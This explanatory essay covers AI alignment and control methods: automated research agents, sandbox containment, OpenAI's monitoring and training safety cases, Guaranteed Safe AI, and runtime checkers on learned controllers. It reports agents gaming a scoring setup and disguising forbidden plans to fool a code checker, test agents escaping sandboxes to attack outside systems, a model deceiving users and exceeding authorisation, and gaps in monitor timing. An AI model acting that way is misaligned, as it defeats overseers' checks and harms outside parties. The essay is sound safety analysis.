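Iteration can work well when developers know what they are looking for, as an experiment from August 2026 shows. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten faults, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, invented facts and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, AI agents looked for a way to train it out of a small open model with two to seven billion parameters.

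Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and received a score. It then repeated the process with access to the other agents' results. The agents knew which tests would produce the score but never saw the questions, and they could not copy answers from a stronger model.

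Each fault had three to five tests. On each test, the score was the fraction of the gap that a method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests but only 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4

and a method that makes no progress on one test scores zero. This discourages methods that work only on particular tests. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

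For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on an extra test hidden from the agents. The best methods reduced almost every fault in longer conversations with Petri, an automated auditor designed to provoke bad behaviour. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

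Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, since the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scores, each with some random error. If 150 methods were equally good and the random error had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the top score would be about 5 points too high on average. An error of that size is too small to explain the difference on deception, but it could matter where the results were close.

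In a further trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its roughly 2,400 examples had raised the unfinished model's Petri score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

These results are good evidence that iteration works on faults people can already measure. The main limit, stated in the paper's title, is that all ten faults were well characterised. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have nothing to improve on if a failure is new or too rare to have a test. They did not check whether the repairs survive long further training on other tasks, and they did not test the first premise of the case for iteration, that dangerous failures appear early.

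The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan so that the program checking their code would approve it. None of the reported results came from these attempts. However, Claude Opus 4.8 made the final judgement on suspected cases, so any kind of cheating that it fails to recognise would be missing from the count.

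### When a test is not isolated

Iteration also requires the tests to be harmless. To test whether a model can attack computers, developers usually run it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from outside systems. One reader answered Soares by suggesting a sandbox with mathematically proven security, in which people could get useful work from a powerful AI without giving it a high-stakes choice.

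In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, another of its agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, as the blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The assumption that a test environment is isolated is an idealisation, and it was false in both cases. A sandbox that has held weaker models is validated only for those models. Developers can no longer take isolation for granted when deciding that a test is safe, though the incidents do not prove that isolation is impossible.

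OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the July incident as one reason for strengthening the company's monitoring, alignment and containment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It isolated untrusted code more strictly and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It also expanded automatic monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

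Monitoring is a form of feedback, so delay limits what it can do. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that a likely serious violation is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. An agent that takes one action a second could take 3,600 in that hour. A pause after an hour may be soon enough to interrupt a long intrusion, but not to stop an agent from sending out a stolen password.

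In November, OpenAI announced stricter measures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now considers training frontier models responsible only if they have no live internet access, and teams of its strongest models attack the sandboxes to test them. As with a load test on a bridge, a sandbox that holds is evidence only about attackers up to the strength of those used, and the next model may be stronger.

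Some evidence from the same months favours iteration. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, it deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor did and more often went beyond what they had authorised. Testing revealed these faults before the model reached the public. But the newer model was worse in these respects, so developers can't assume that progress against a fault will carry over to the next version.

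Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety* that investigators of the July attack relied on the agents' written reasoning, and that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. If that continues, developers will have more trouble finding out why a failure happened, which they need to know before they can be confident that they have fixed it.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a much more theoretical approach called Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

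Consider a small neural network that controls the gates of a reservoir. In the world model, rain raises the water by at most 2 metres a day, and the gates can lower it by up to 3:

tomorrow's level = today's level + inflow − release

The specification is that the level must never exceed 20 metres. If today's level is h, the verifier has to show that the network releases at least h − 18 metres for every h up to 20. Tomorrow's level is then at most h + 2 − (h − 18) = 20, and the same reasoning applies to every later day. The network takes a single number as input, so a program can check the whole range without testing levels one by one. The proof would not depend on how the network had learned its rule.

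Andrew Dickson objected that such a proof guarantees its conclusion only for the model and is just an estimate for the real world. If the network releases 2 metres of water from a full reservoir (20 metres) and a storm adds 3, the level reaches 21 metres even though every step of the proof is correct. Dickson added that engineers usually base their estimates of how often real systems fail on past results, not on models made in advance.

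Steve Omohundro, one of the researchers behind the proposal, replied with an example from engineering practice. Handbooks of mechanical design contain precise equations for gears, bearings and springs, along with tables of measured constants. Engineers get these partly from physics and partly from experiments, and need fewer experiments when they know more physics. They then use them to calculate an upper limit on the chance of failure. Omohundro wants computers to also prove those calculations correct.

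Both are right about different steps. A proof can't remove uncertainty about the world, but it can reduce a large question to a smaller one. The owners of the reservoir can ask whether the inflow will ever exceed 2 metres a day, for which hydrologists have relevant records, instead of whether a network they don't understand will ever flood the valley. Similarly, a guarantee in robust control is as good as the assumed bound on the model's error. The proof helps little if the remaining question is as hard as the original one. For a system that advises millions of people, the world model would have to include how people respond to the advice, and nobody knows how large the model's errors would be.

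Omohundro also thinks that weak models are often adequate against human adversaries, but that powerful AI systems will search for gaps in the models. His example is Rowhammer, in which an attacker repeatedly reads certain cells in computer memory to flip bits in neighbouring ones, and can use this to steal cryptographic keys. The chip's designers had assumed that reading one cell does not change the others. Omohundro wants a formal model of the electrical effect, and software that provably avoids the harmful patterns. His example also supports Dickson, since somebody had to discover Rowhammer before anyone could model it.

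Britain's research agency ARIA began a £59 million programme based on this approach in 2024. Verification has since advanced faster than the other two parts, now that AI systems can write the proofs. But the published successes are mostly for programs whose correct behaviour people can define exactly, such as cryptographic libraries. Bugs in verified software have also tended to be in the specifications and surrounding code. Levine describes a similar problem with a hypothetical tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians. The tool correctly proves a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted.

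### What a safety case contains

In aviation, rail and nuclear power, engineers combine theory, tests and operating experience in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases as one way for developers of the most capable AI systems to explain why they consider those systems safe enough.

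*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form of a safety case, which has claims, arguments and evidence. A developer might claim that a model can't help an untrained person break into a hospital's computers. The evidence might be that the model failed at a set of simpler break-ins, even with help from experts. The argument has to give a reason to think that a model that fails the simpler tasks would also fail the harder one. Critics can then challenge that reason, for example by pointing out that the experts had only a week.

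An aircraft's safety case starts from a claim about the whole aircraft and divides it into claims about parts, operating conditions and procedures. Lee and colleagues explain that this works because engineers design the parts to precise specifications and can search systematically for ways the parts might fail. Once the case is accepted, it stays largely valid until the design changes.

Trained AI systems break these assumptions. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, and a new prompt or tool can change its behaviour. A company that builds a product on another company's model may not control when the model changes. There is often no agreed right answer to measure against, so the developer argues that the system is no worse than what people used before.

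Arguments of that last kind need a fixed baseline. If testers can't detect an increase in the failure rate of less than 2%, each new version could fail up to 2% more often than the one before, and 20 versions could raise the failure rate by 49% without any of them looking worse than its predecessor. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this.

Small changes can invalidate the evidence even in ordinary software. Shaw gives the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that sent its customers a faulty configuration file in July 2024 and caused outages on 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had validated its code that February and regarded the new file as mere data. In a neural network, almost everything that determines behaviour is data in this sense, so retraining the network changes its design.

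A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The official review, by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and they treated the safety case largely as paperwork. AI companies have at least as much incentive to assume their products are safe, because they need to release them to stay ahead of competitors.

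### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as a goal, and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, summarises OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The documents must cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model and how monitors watch it. Developers must also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response. If staff leave a high-priority alert unanswered for too long, training stops automatically. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes an objection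 report, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the run.

The objection report is a sensible remedy for what went wrong with the Nimrod, because it makes someone responsible for doubting the conclusion. But the objector and everyone with a veto work for the company that wants the model. The guidelines would give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the documents, and would require the company to publish the results of investigations into serious incidents. thezvi was unsure the plan would be enough, but thought full implementation would greatly improve on the existing situation at OpenAI.

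A safety case for training covers a model that changes with each round of training, so evidence about the model's behaviour soon goes out of date, whereas the sandbox and monitors stay the same unless somebody alters them. OpenAI therefore relies more on the sandbox and monitors during training, and more on the model's own alignment after release. By November it reported that it had introduced safety cases. It is too early to tell whether they are any good, but a useful sign would be how often they lead OpenAI to stop a training run.

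### A learned component inside a checked system

Engineers can combine both approaches in one system. They can let a trained network make the decisions and have a simpler component, which they do understand, check each decision before it takes effect.

Suppose a network drives a car towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. Every τ seconds it proposes an acceleration a. The checker lets the proposal through only if the car could carry it out for τ seconds and still stop in time by braking at a rate b:

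d ≥ vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

At 15 metres a second, with a = 2, τ = 0.1 and b = 6, the right side comes to 20.8 metres. If the obstacle is nearer than that, the checker rejects the proposal and brakes. This works even if nobody knows why the network proposed accelerating. But the formula assumes that the car can brake at b = 6. If ice reduces b to 2, a car that starts braking at the last permitted moment hits the obstacle at over 12 metres a second.

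In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) describe related methods, including filters that use a model of the system to keep a learned controller safe. They observe that switching to a traditional system at a safety threshold suits more applications than most methods borrowed from control theory, but restricts what the AI can do. For example, a checker that assumes every road is icy would keep a car safe but make it too slow for anyone to want.

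The design works only under certain conditions, and the table applies them to the car and to a model that approves payments.

| Condition | Driverless car | Model that approves payments |
|---|---|---|
| The checker can measure the danger | Yes, if its sensors detect the obstacle | Yes for the amount, but not for whether the invoice is honest |
| A safe fallback is always available | Braking, unless the road is too slippery or another car is close behind | Holding the payment for a person to review |
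| Every action passes through the checker | The network has no other connection to the controls | The model has no other access to the account |
| The checker stays valid when things change | Engineers revise b for new tyres or a heavier load | Staff revise the cap when the company's normal payments change |

The first condition is often the hardest to meet. If a car depends on a neural network to recognise a cyclist, and the network misses her, the checker has no distance to put in the formula. The guarantee therefore covers braking but not detecting the cyclist. A separate radar that reports any solid object without having to identify it would help, as long as it doesn't fail in the same weather as the cameras.

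The 2026 incidents are most relevant to the requirement that every action pass through the checker. A cap of £5,000 a day limits a company's loss to that amount only if the model can't obtain someone else's password or get another program to send the money. A designer can usually rule this out for a network that produces one number, such as an acceleration. Ruling it out is much harder for an agent that writes and runs code, because the designer has to secure every program and account the agent can reach.

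The design also suits some jobs better than others. Shaw warns that successful software tends to take on new responsibilities while people supervise it less, and that the confidence required should rise accordingly. A company that first uses a model for small payments may later let it choose suppliers and negotiate contracts. A cap still limits the cost of each mistake, but no simple formula can identify a bad contract, so a person or another trained model would have to check them. A person may be too slow to read every contract, and a second model trained on much the same data as the first may miss the same bad ones.
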